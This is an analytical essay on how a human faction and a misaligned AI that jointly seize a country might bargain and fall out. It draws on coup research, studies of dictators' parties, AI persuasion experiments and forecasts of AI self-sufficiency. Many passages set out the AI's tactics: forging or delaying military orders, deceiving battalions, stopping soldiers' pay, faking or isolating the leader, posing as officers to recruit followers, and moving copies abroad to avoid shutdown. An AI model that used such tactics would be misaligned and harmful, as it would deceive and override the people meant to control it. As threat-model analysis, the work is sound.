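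Even an army that is 90% human may not help the faction much if AI carries messages between the soldiers and their leaders. Steckler's helicopters would still fly without the internet, but their crews need to know where to go and whom to fight. The AI could delay an order to occupy the data centres or forge another cancelling it. It could also tell each battalion that the others were staying in barracks, which might be enough to keep all of them there.

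Suppose only a third of the 90 human battalions can communicate without the AI, so the faction can reliably reach only 30. If the AI also stops everyone's pay, and only a third of those 30 keep fighting, the faction has ten battalions left, the same number as the AI. The other 80 haven't changed sides and still have all their weapons, but the faction can't use them during the break with the AI.

Deception of this kind probably wouldn't last. Officers know one another, and a head of government can drive to a barracks and speak to the soldiers in person. But the AI may need to deceive them for only a few hours, for instance while it moves its work to other computers. Stopping the soldiers' pay would take longer to have an effect, so the AI could gain little from it if the break was over in a day.

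Soldiers' standing orders for losing contact with their commander also matter. If guards at the data centres have orders to cut the power, the AI has a strong reason to keep communications open, but if they have orders to wait, it can gain time by cutting them off. An outsider may be unable to learn these orders, but may be able to find out whether the army still practises operating with its networks switched off, and whether its pay office could find the soldiers' names without the AI's help.

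## Legitimacy and human followers

If the human faction and the AI openly turn against each other, an officer who loses contact with headquarters has to guess what the rest of the army will do. One of the best clues is a well-known person giving orders in public. The faction has such people, including the head of government, while the AI would have to win one over or fake one.

### Officers and the side they expect to win

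*Seizing power* (Singh, 2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and on about 300 hours of interviews, to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh, a political scientist, treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person does best by doing what most others do. Hardly anyone in an army wants a civil war or a place on the losing side, so officers join the side they expect to win. Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of the book by the historian Danny Orbach.

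A small part of an army can therefore take over a country even if most of the other soldiers would rather it didn't. In the AXRP episode, Davidson describes one of the methods from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander suspects that the others really have agreed, so nobody objects, and the silence convinces each of them that the rest are on board.

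Suppose ten commanders all dislike the government. The first will join a coup only if a general they all know leads it, the second only after one commander has joined, the third only after two have, and so on. If the general leads the coup, all ten join. If a stranger leads it, none of them join, although they dislike the government just as much.

In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio guide to following coups, Singh said a known face has this effect because a general would be unlikely to risk appearing in public and taking charge unless he expected to succeed, so people believe him. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television in his military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup.

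A leader who appears in public can make a plot look stronger, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose officers initially think a plot is as likely to be strong as weak. If the leader of a strong plot would appear in public 90% of the time, and the leader of a weak one only 30% of the time, then seeing the leader raises the officers' estimate that the plot is strong from 50% to 75%. An anonymous statement leaves the estimate at 50%, because it puts nobody at risk and so weak plotters issue it as readily as strong ones.

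An AI's statements would have the same weakness. Officers can't see what the AI would lose if it failed, and they have never served under it. The AI might do better with a fake video of the head of government. But once officers know that an AI can make such videos, they will also doubt the real leader's broadcasts. An in-person visit would still convince them, and so might a phone call between old friends who can test each other with something neither ever wrote down. The AI may therefore gain more by keeping the leader away from the barracks than by imitating the leader well.

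Orbach thinks Singh's theory is useful but leaves too much out. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and his sample starts in 1950, so it misses the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. Orbach has studied the German officers who tried to kill Hitler and take over the government in July 1944. They assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, as Singh would have advised, but this worked only while people thought Hitler might be dead. Both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers wouldn't follow anyone else as long as he was alive.

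The Turkish plotters of 2016 also followed much of the theory by seizing a major television station and announcing that they were in charge. They still lost, because President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. As *Turkey* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out, the ruling party had the money and media to mobilize people quickly. A leader with an organized following and one working channel apparently doesn't need to control the television station.

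Soldiers' beliefs about who has the right to rule limit what anyone can lead them to expect. These beliefs help the faction if soldiers regard the head of government as their lawful commander. But the head of government would be a usurper after the suspension of the legislature, and if soldiers recognize this, their beliefs may help neither partner.

### What a regime still needs people for

Once the coup has succeeded, the AI no longer needs a familiar person to win over the army, at least until someone attempts another coup. The human partners' position would start to weaken immediately if they contributed nothing else, but a regime still needs people for other things.

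The most valuable asset human followers provide is probably obedience that nobody has to enforce. In a country of 50 million adults, if 99% follow the rules because they accept the regime or can't be bothered to resist, it has to deal with the other 500,000. If only 90% do, it has to deal with five million, and it will need far more police or machines. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because people were so dissatisfied.

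People also pay taxes and keep the power stations running, and they presumably do both more willingly for a government they accept. A regime will need their labour less as machines take over the work. A tax strike would hurt both partners, since they depend on the same revenue. The human partner gains an advantage only if people would pay taxes to a government that included the human leader but would refuse to pay a government without that leader.

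Foreign governments can also make a title valuable, because they decide whose ambassadors to receive and whose signature releases a country's money abroad. In 2019 Britain recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president, though he controlled hardly any of the country. The recognition helped keep Nicolás Maduro's government, which did control it, from withdrawing nearly $2 billion in gold from the Bank of England. But Guaidó's title was much more useful for denying Maduro the gold than for using it, since Guaidó couldn't use the gold to take over the ministries in Caracas. An AI partner would need a human's signature to claim or block assets abroad in this way, since no country has recognized an AI as a head of state.

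Followers can also warn a ruler about plots, as Antonia reportedly warned Tiberius. Informers would still be useful even if an AI read everyone's messages, because careful plotters will meet in person, and then a loyal sergeant may learn more than the AI does. A sergeant who distrusts machines might tell only the head of government.

### Parties that dictators create after taking power

The best evidence that followers keep their value is in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a chapter of Geddes, Wright and Frantz's 2018 book on dictatorships since 1946. About 60% of the groups that set up these dictatorships had not organized as a party beforehand. Of those groups, 38% created a party after taking power, 9% took over an existing one, and the rest ruled without one.

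Regimes without a party collapsed at an average rate of 10.1% a year, compared with 4.5% for those that created a party after taking power. At these rates, about 34% of the regimes without a party would survive ten years, compared with 63% of those with a new one. The comparison is fairly informative because both kinds of regime usually came to power in the same way, most often in a coup. Regimes whose party existed before the takeover collapsed at a lower rate, 3.8% a year if the party had started out by contesting elections and 1.9% if it had led an insurgency.

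Geddes, Wright and Frantz attribute the pattern to the danger officers pose to a military dictator. Coups by fewer than 20 men have sometimes succeeded, so even generals who sincerely promise support can't guarantee that none of their subordinates will try one. A dictator who organizes civilians makes a coup less attractive, because officers don't want to order their troops to fire on a crowd.

In Paraguay, for example, two senior officers publicly attacked a treaty that the dictator Alfredo Stroessner had signed. His party responded by assembling more than 1,400 cars and trucks and bringing 50,000 people to a demonstration in the capital, where it gave them red T-shirts and lunch. The army dropped its objections. Dictators often also expect local party officials to report strangers and suspicious meetings, which makes plotting harder.

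The evidence linking new parties to fewer coups is weaker than the evidence linking them to longer survival. New parties were associated with fewer coups that replaced the leader but kept the regime, but not with fewer coups that ended the regime, and some of the estimates were only weakly significant. Dictators who created parties also protected themselves in other ways. In 72% of their regimes the dictator took personal control of internal security, compared with 27% of regimes that never had a party, and they were three times as likely to set up new paramilitary forces. The party may therefore explain only part of their survival.

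*All Power to the Party* adds that parties created by sitting dictators tend to be weak, since a strong party is expensive and has to share the spoils more widely. But Geddes and colleagues find that even bad parties can be useful. Local officials of Mobutu Sese Seko's party in Zaire had a reputation for arrogance and threats, but they could still fill a square because people were afraid to stay at home.

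The most relevant result for a joint regime is that new parties seem to protect rulers against their own allies, and the AI is such an ally. A party would give the two leaders in the invented case many people who could carry messages, occupy buildings and report on the AI without going through it. The party would help much less if the AI kept the membership lists and chose the local officials. It would also help less once machines did the policing, because a machine may not refuse to fire on a crowd.

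An ally who expects its partner to form a political party may try to stop it. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, who ruled Colombia in the 1950s, quietly dropped his plan for a party after meeting for several hours with more than a hundred furious officers. A misaligned AI would have the same motive, but it could just keep delaying the party's registration system.

Organized followers can also threaten both partners. *What happens when a strongman dictator creates his own political party?* (Frantz, 2017) found that regimes under strongman rulers were more likely to become democracies if the ruler had created a party, because doing so disrupts the elite. The human faction may gain followers as a counterweight to the AI and later lose power to them.

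### Whether an AI could have followers of its own

If the AI could persuade people to follow it directly, it would need its human partners much less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiments. In conversations averaging nine minutes, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people 11.8 points toward its position, GPT-4.5 10.5 points and Grok-3 about nine.

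A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to three or four. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

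AI has since overtaken very good human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. After extra coaching, the debaters could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length, which suggests that much of AI's advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly.

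Getting people to act is a different task for an AI from getting them to agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that needed followers quickly would therefore probably look for people who already supported it.

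A few people already side with a particular AI model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, user protests led the company to restore it within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of this protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

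The movement outlasted the first burst of anger. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision.

Neither the experiments nor the protests show that people would obey an AI. The participants in the experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot about public policy, and signing a petition put them in no danger. The protesters wanted a company to keep a product, and neither study reports that GPT-4o organized them. Refusing an order to cut a data centre's power would take much more commitment, particularly if the order came from someone armed. It would also mean accepting the AI's right to decide, which nobody in these studies had to do.

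The AI may not need a general following, however. If only one person in 10,000 were devoted enough to take serious risks for it, a country of 50 million adults would have 5,000 such people. They could hardly govern the country, but a handful of them in the right control rooms could delay a shutdown. The AI could also recruit people by posing as an officer or a party official in messages. These followers would be loyal to an invented human, and the AI might lose them all if they discovered the deception.

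### Swapping one human front for another

An AI that can't rule in its own name might still be able to choose who rules for it. In the earlier calculation, a faction got half the joint value if it was the AI's only possible partner, but a sixth if another faction could replace it. The head of government's bargaining position therefore depends a good deal on whether someone else could provide the same public legitimacy and legal authority.

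In the invented case, the chief executive is an obvious candidate but probably a poor one, because soldiers have no habit of obeying the head of a technology company. A deputy head of government or a popular general would be more plausible. When the conspirators suspended the legislature, they also closed the lawful route for changing the country's leader. This protects the head of government from being voted out, but it also lets a successor take over without winning a vote.

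Replacing the human leader is risky for the AI because every officer would again have to guess whom the others will obey. Suppose the regime is worth 100 to the AI, which gives up 20 of this to keep the present leader content. A new figurehead would accept 5, but the AI would get nothing if the army rejected the replacement. The AI gains from the change only if the army is more than about 84% likely (80/95) to accept it, and few people who know much about armies would be that confident.

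A leader who suspects any of this can make the troops even less likely to accept a replacement by visiting them often and keeping no deputy whom they know. Both partners would then lack a familiar successor if the leader fell ill. The new front may also be less grateful than the AI hopes, since anyone who gets the job because an AI removed the previous holder has strong reason to look immediately for a way to shut the AI down.

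The AI could avoid these risks by keeping the leader in office but isolated. Orders would still carry the leader's signature, so officers would not have to guess who was in charge, and visitors would be told that the leader was resting. This would last only until someone managed to see the leader, or the leader tried to give an order that the AI opposed.

### Four rulers and the people behind them

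Powerful people behind a ruler have sometimes kept the ruler in place and sometimes taken the throne themselves. The four cases below show how much a title helped its holder after a falling-out with a partner who held other assets. These illustrations were chosen for their differences, so they don't show how often the holder of a title wins.

By the eighth century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks had little apart from their title. The mayors of the palace, originally the chief officers of the royal household, commanded the army and gave out land and offices. After King Theuderic IV died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel ruled without a king until his own death in 741. His sons then faced revolts, and in 743 they put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne, so the title was evidently still useful to them.

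In 751 one of these sons, Pepin, took the title as well. According to the Frankish annals, he first asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for kings to have no power, and the pope replied that the man who had the power should be king. Pepin then had the Frankish nobles acclaim him, and he sent Childeric to a monastery with his long royal hair cut off. Soldiers and patronage settled the matter, because Childeric had neither. But Pepin seems to have wanted a substitute for the old dynasty's prestige before he acted, and the Church could supply one. (Most of the surviving accounts come from writers who favoured Pepin's family, and some historians doubt that he consulted the pope at all.)

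Japan's military rulers never took the throne for themselves. From the late 12th century, the shoguns, or regents acting in their name, commanded the warriors and controlled much of the land, while the emperor remained in Kyoto and formally appointed each shogun. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on warriors to overthrow the military government in Kamakura. The government's army captured Kyoto within about a month and exiled him to a remote island. Superior force decided the conflict, because Go-Toba's prestige had not brought him nearly enough soldiers. Yet the victors kept the office of emperor and put another man on the throne.

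Japan's emperors kept their title through more than six centuries without power, apart from a brief revival of imperial rule in the 1330s. In 1868 the opponents of the last shogun used the title to give their own government legitimacy. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior generals sympathized with them. According to Orbach, the rebels' chances ended when the emperor ordered the army to put them down, because even their supporters thought his authority was divine. An AI that left a head of government with nothing to do but sign its decisions would therefore have to worry that others might use the title for their own ends.

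Egypt in 1952 is closer to Singh's theory. Gamal Abdel Nasser, who led the Free Officers' conspiracy, was a 34-year-old lieutenant colonel. He and his friends put forward General Mohamed Naguib, a respected veteran of the 1948 war, who became prime minister and then president and was well liked by the public. But Nasser had the network of officers, and in 1953 his close friend Abdel Hakim Amer took command of the armed forces.

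In February 1954 the officers' council announced that Naguib had resigned, but crowds and part of the cavalry forced it to reinstate him within days. Over the following weeks, Nasser removed Naguib's supporters from the army, while his allies organized a transport strike and demonstrations of their own. By November Naguib was under house arrest. His popularity had returned him to office, but Nasser won the conflict because he controlled the army and could decide which officers kept their commands. Nasser also learned to value civilian followers. Geddes and colleagues mention that he later created a party to strengthen himself against his fellow officers.

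In Sudan, the front man prevailed over his partner. Brigadier Omar al-Bashir took power in June 1989 in a coup planned with Hassan al-Turabi's Islamist movement. To hide his part in it, Turabi went to prison for some months along with other politicians. Many people thought Turabi was the real ruler, and he had the ideas, the movement and its loyal members throughout the government, but Bashir had the presidency and the army.

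By 1999 Turabi was speaker of parliament and was promoting constitutional changes to reduce the president's powers. In December, shortly before parliament could vote, Bashir declared a state of emergency, dissolved parliament and sent soldiers to the building. The army settled the immediate conflict, but Turabi might still have crippled the government if his followers had walked out of it. Many of the most senior ones stayed. Their salaries and careers now depended on the state that Bashir headed, and some had already turned against Turabi.

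An AI that governs through a human front could lose as Turabi did if soldiers obeyed the front and human officials were willing to keep working without the AI. The AI would be in a stronger position than Turabi if its own agents did the officials' work, because the front might not be able to keep those agents by paying them.

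## How the balance moves in the years after the seizure

In the invented case, the head of government's greatest service was persuading the army to stand aside. A year later, the regime has little further use for this, so it is a spent contribution, one that was needed for the seizure but is not needed again. The crews who keep electricity flowing to the data centres make a recurring contribution, because the regime would collapse within days if they stopped. Over the years, bargaining power comes mostly from recurring contributions, since neither partner has to keep rewarding the other for help it has already received.

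This seems to weaken the faction, whose speciality was mobilizing people, but much of the AI's work is over too. Nobody needs its plan for the coup or its guesses about which officers would resist any more, and a break-in at an opposition party has little further use once the party's leaders are in prison.

| | Largely spent after the seizure | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| **Faction** | Getting the army to stand aside; keeping the plot secret; letting the agents into the ministries' systems | The leader's signature and public standing; soldiers and police; labour in power stations, repair shops and data centres |
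| **AI** | Planning the coup; predicting who would resist; breaking into opponents' networks | Issuing orders and paying soldiers; surveillance; operating part of the drone force; research |

A contribution that ended with the seizure can still leave a partner with an advantage. The AI may still have access to the systems it broke into, if nobody has checked them since. The officers who stood aside could face trial if the old government returned, so they have their own reasons to protect the leader. Such an advantage would help in an open break between the partners, so it strengthens that partner's fallback position.

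The balance then depends on how quickly each partner can replace what the other supplies. If the faction needed one year to train enough clerks to run the payroll, and the AI needed five to automate the power stations, the balance would shift toward the faction first. In the long run the AI probably has the easier task, because a power station needs much the same repairs every year, while the clerks would have to replace a system that keeps improving and taking on new work.

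### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company can choose among several countries and knows how to extract the ore, so a government that wants a mine has to offer generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it. Local firms gradually learn the business, and the government starts to resent the profits going abroad. Vernon later summed up the government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). The government raises taxes and may eventually seize the mine.

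Say a mine costs 60 to build and 10 to run, and produces ore worth 100. The company won't build it unless it expects to keep at least 70. After spending the 60, it will keep the mine open for anything above 10, so the government can break its promise and take almost 90.

The faction resembles the mining company in some ways. It has already delivered the army and the ministries and can't easily take them back. Meanwhile, the AI agents in the ministries are learning the work, as local mining firms did.

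The evidence for Vernon's model comes mainly from mines and oil wells, especially the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s. The model did much worse when researchers tested it on manufacturing. Factories are smaller and easier to move, and a company that keeps bringing in new technology gives the government a reason to treat it well. Eden and colleagues report that in Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest before the foreign carmakers arrived, and that the carmakers gained power later, when local suppliers had come to depend on them. Vernon's model suggests that the faction will lose leverage, but the AI may keep its own, because an AI that improves every year is more like a carmaker than a mine, and manufacturing is the model's main exception.

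The analogy breaks down because neither partner in a joint seizure clearly has all the powers of the host government in Vernon's account, which has the police, makes the law and controls the territory. As long as the army is mostly human, the faction is more like the host government, and the AI's three data centres are as immovable as any mine. The roles could reverse once machines do the guarding. A defeated faction could also lose everything, whereas a nationalized company lost only one of its businesses. And although a mining company could not move its mine, the AI may be able to move copies of itself abroad.

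Some companies protected themselves by building alliances. When Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971, Kennecott, which had allies inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had none in Chile, got nothing. By the same reasoning, a faction would do better to ensure that its fall would hurt officials, foreign lenders and army suppliers. This protection works only against a partner that cares how those groups react. Chile had to consider its future credit and trade, but a misaligned AI with its own power stations and factories might need neither.

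### When AI could do without human labour

The largest recurring human contribution is physical work. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a definition for when AI would no longer need it. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems could use their existing machines and industry to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human died.

Self-sufficiency is a very demanding standard for AI systems. Just to keep running, they would have to repair the power grid and their data centers, and replace whatever wore out. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and build new power stations, with robots doing all the work. Later they would need new science to get around shortages. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and probably would within ten.

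Cotra's definition depends on what the AI actually runs as well as what it could run. If everyone died while people still maintained the power stations, an AI that could in theory maintain them might not build the necessary robots in time. The faction therefore has some room to slow the process by keeping people in those jobs. But Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough.

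A joint regime could reach a turning point well before this. If the partners openly split, the AI only has to outlast the faction, and chips already in a data centre can keep working for years. The AI could therefore manage without chip factories for some time if it had electricity, spare parts and a way to make repairs. Cotra also thinks AI could plausibly control the world while still needing people for important physical tasks.

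Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path to full automation into stages, which different sectors of the economy can reach at different times. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce some output in it without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow it down more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output, because working with them would lower output more than their work raises it.

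Farming hasn't even reached the first stage. Harvests might fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, who still drive the tractors and decide what to plant. People and machines can both be almost indispensable, like Emerson's mutually dependent partners.

The stages matter to a joint regime because they show how much the AI could do alone. Before adequacy in power and repairs, the AI would be left with almost nothing if it broke with the human faction. At adequacy it would be left with more, though a break would still do it serious harm. At supremacy, the faction's workers add nothing the AI would bargain for.

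Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power stations. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it, and that it might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would reach each stage later, since AI would first have to learn the physical skills and companies would have to build enough machines for it to operate. On this view, the engineers who develop the AI would lose their leverage before electricians and others who do the physical work.

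In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching the tasks in Cotra's January predictions 30% to 50% sooner than she had forecast. Mathematics was far ahead, but AI had not yet organized a 100-guest wedding on its own. Cotra didn't think the early results should automatically raise her estimates for the larger milestones. Organizing a wedding is probably better evidence than proving a theorem that an AI could keep a power grid supplied with parts.

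### Lee's slower forecast

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra, who works at METR, debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunch, and they seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened, and Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits are part of the reason. He expects humanoid robots to need another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of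 cheap, reliable machines. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory.

He also worries about unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

Cotra thinks robots are useless today mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, and AI is improving quickly. AI companies also have good reason to train AI on the unwritten skills of chip workers, since a chip shortage is holding the companies back. A more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She adds that very advanced AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, though Lee thinks that could take decades.

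Both agree that the number, quality and cost of robots will show who is right. In a joint regime, the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge might be less of an obstacle than in Lee's example, because the workers would not have disappeared. The AI could watch them for years before trying to do without them.

### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra and Lee come closer to agreement on a weaker milestone, where the AI would still need people, but mainly for manual work. Workers would wear cameras so the AI could see what they saw, and earpieces so it could tell them what to do. A worker might replace a part in a chip factory without knowing what the part was for.

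Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can affordably replace people, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because even if a robot might do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine, somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. The same goes for climbing telephone poles or crawling under buildings to connect cables. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them properly, and she would like someone to map every stage of production and track how the number changes.

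The number of workers the AI needs matters greatly to the faction. An AI that needed only 5,000 could offer high wages, threaten people, or turn to its few devoted followers. In a country with 50 million adults, an AI that needed 20 million workers would depend on 40% of them, and if a quarter of those workers stopped, it would be five million short. Cotra similarly argues that AI takeover in general becomes easier once a small group of defectors or coerced people could do the remaining work.

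Workers' skill matters as much as their numbers. An electrician with 20 years' experience is hard to replace, so a faction that has the electricians' loyalty can deny the AI something valuable. But if the AI can instruct workers through an earpiece, almost any healthy adult can do the job. The electricians are then as replaceable as the skipper in Hart and Moore's yacht example, and can no longer hold out for better terms.

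Even a very large workforce gives the faction leverage only if people would stop work when the faction asked them to. The AI may be paying the workers, and it would be talking to them all day. It could reassign anyone who seemed unreliable, or divide a job so that nobody understood enough of it to cause trouble. The workers might also strike against both partners. The faction may need soldiers to stop such a strike, and its leverage would then come from the soldiers.

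### How many robots there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put world production of humanoid robots at about 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. They warn that this growth rate is unreliable because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

Production has continued to rise quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Counts for the first half of the year differ considerably. The research firm IDC counted just over 19,000 from China, which implies about 24,000 worldwide (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026), while a Chinese industry body counted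 more than 40,000 from China (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). They presumably define "humanoid robot" or "shipment" differently.

Very few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps a data centre running. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reported that entertainment, education, research and data collection still accounted for more than 60% of the roughly 22,000 robots in Counterpoint's first-half count. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from shops, theme parks and public places. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The number is rising, but the use of robots to greet theme park visitors is weak evidence that robots could repair a transformer.

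If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, factories would still need time to produce them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary human management and mostly leave out robots that build other robots, so an AI partner might increase production faster.

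Lee's point about durability matters a lot here. At five million robots a year, a country or alliance would have about ten million working robots if each lasted two years, but only 2.5 million if each lasted six months. Ten million robots working nearly around the clock might replace 30 million people, which would be enough for even Lee's lower estimates. With 2.5 million, the AI would still need a great many human workers.

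AI 2027, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, imagines two endings. In one, a misaligned AI keeps the trust of governments while people help it build a robot economy. In 2030, when it no longer needs people and they have begun to get in its way, it kills nearly all of them. Cotra cites the scenario as an example of AI getting people to supply what it needs to become self-sufficient. The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the dates, but it shows why years of good relations would be weak evidence about a partner that still needed human labour.

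### The faction's share over six years

By the earlier bargaining formula, the faction's share of a joint value of 100 is (100 + *f* − *a*)/2, where *f* is the faction's fallback and *a* is the AI's. The fallbacks below are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

In the invented case, the faction starts with a fallback of 30 because it could cut the power to three known data centres and most of the army is human. The AI's fallback is 10, since it might have a few copies elsewhere but could hardly run anything with them.

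Two years later, officials have forgotten how to do much of their work, and the AI has automated several power stations and moved some of its agents to data centres abroad. The faction's fallback has fallen to 15 and the AI's has risen to 40. After six years, robots do most of the repairs and machines make up most of the army. The faction's fallback is now 5 and the AI's is 85.

| Time since the seizure | Faction's fallback | AI's fallback | Gain from staying together | Faction's share | AI's share |
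|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Two years | 15 | 40 | 45 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Six years | 5 | 85 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The faction loses 50 points in six years. Its own weakness accounts for only 12.5 of them, because its fallback falls by 25 and half of that drop counts toward the loss. The other 37.5 come from the AI's growing ability to manage alone, so a leader who looked only at the faction's own soldiers, money and popularity would miss the cause of three quarters of the loss.

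The gain from staying together also shrinks from 60 to 10, so by the sixth year a fairly small quarrel could end the partnership. Both partners may foresee this, which gives the faction a reason to break away early and the AI a reason to wait, unless it expects the faction to act first.

Six years is fast, but it is compatible with Cotra's forecast, and the AI in this example doesn't have to be fully self-sufficient. On Lee's timeline, robots would still do little of the work after six years. The AI might have learned a lot about the ministries, but people would still run the power stations and most of the army. Illustrative fallbacks for this slower case are 25 and 20 after six years, 20 and 30 after 20 years, and 5 and 85 only after 50 years.

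| Time since the seizure | Faction's fallback | AI's fallback | Gain from staying together | Faction's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 25 | 20 | 55 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| 20 years | 20 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 years | 5 | 85 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

After six years, the faction's share is 52.5 on the slow timeline and 10 on the fast one. It is better to find out how much of the repair work people still do than to average the two shares, because the average of about 31 describes neither possible regime, even if the timelines are equally likely.

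Even on the slow timeline, the faction falls below half within 20 years, because operating knowledge can move to the AI without robots. Most leaders have less than 50 years left to live, so the head of government and chief executive would probably die before the AI could do without human labour. Their successors might be people the AI had helped to choose.

### What could slow or reverse the shift

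Foreign rivals could keep the partners dependent on each other. If a hostile neighbour would attack as soon as they split, an open break would be worse for both. If the faction's fallback after six years were 0 and the AI's were 50, instead of 5 and 85, the faction's share would be 25 rather than 10. A regime outside China may also need Chinese robots or parts, and foreign suppliers might insist on a contract with a recognized human government. Every new shipment would then require the leader's signature, so a contribution that had been used up would be needed repeatedly. But a foreign threat can also work against the faction, since an army that fears invasion has good reason to automate faster.

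Unrest can bring back the need to mobilize people. If crowds fill the capital, the regime may want a leader whom soldiers recognize, and a party created after the seizure could help rally supporters. This would make the leader more valuable as long as the police were human and the crowds cared what the leader said. An AI with enough loyal machines might prefer to deal with the crowds itself.

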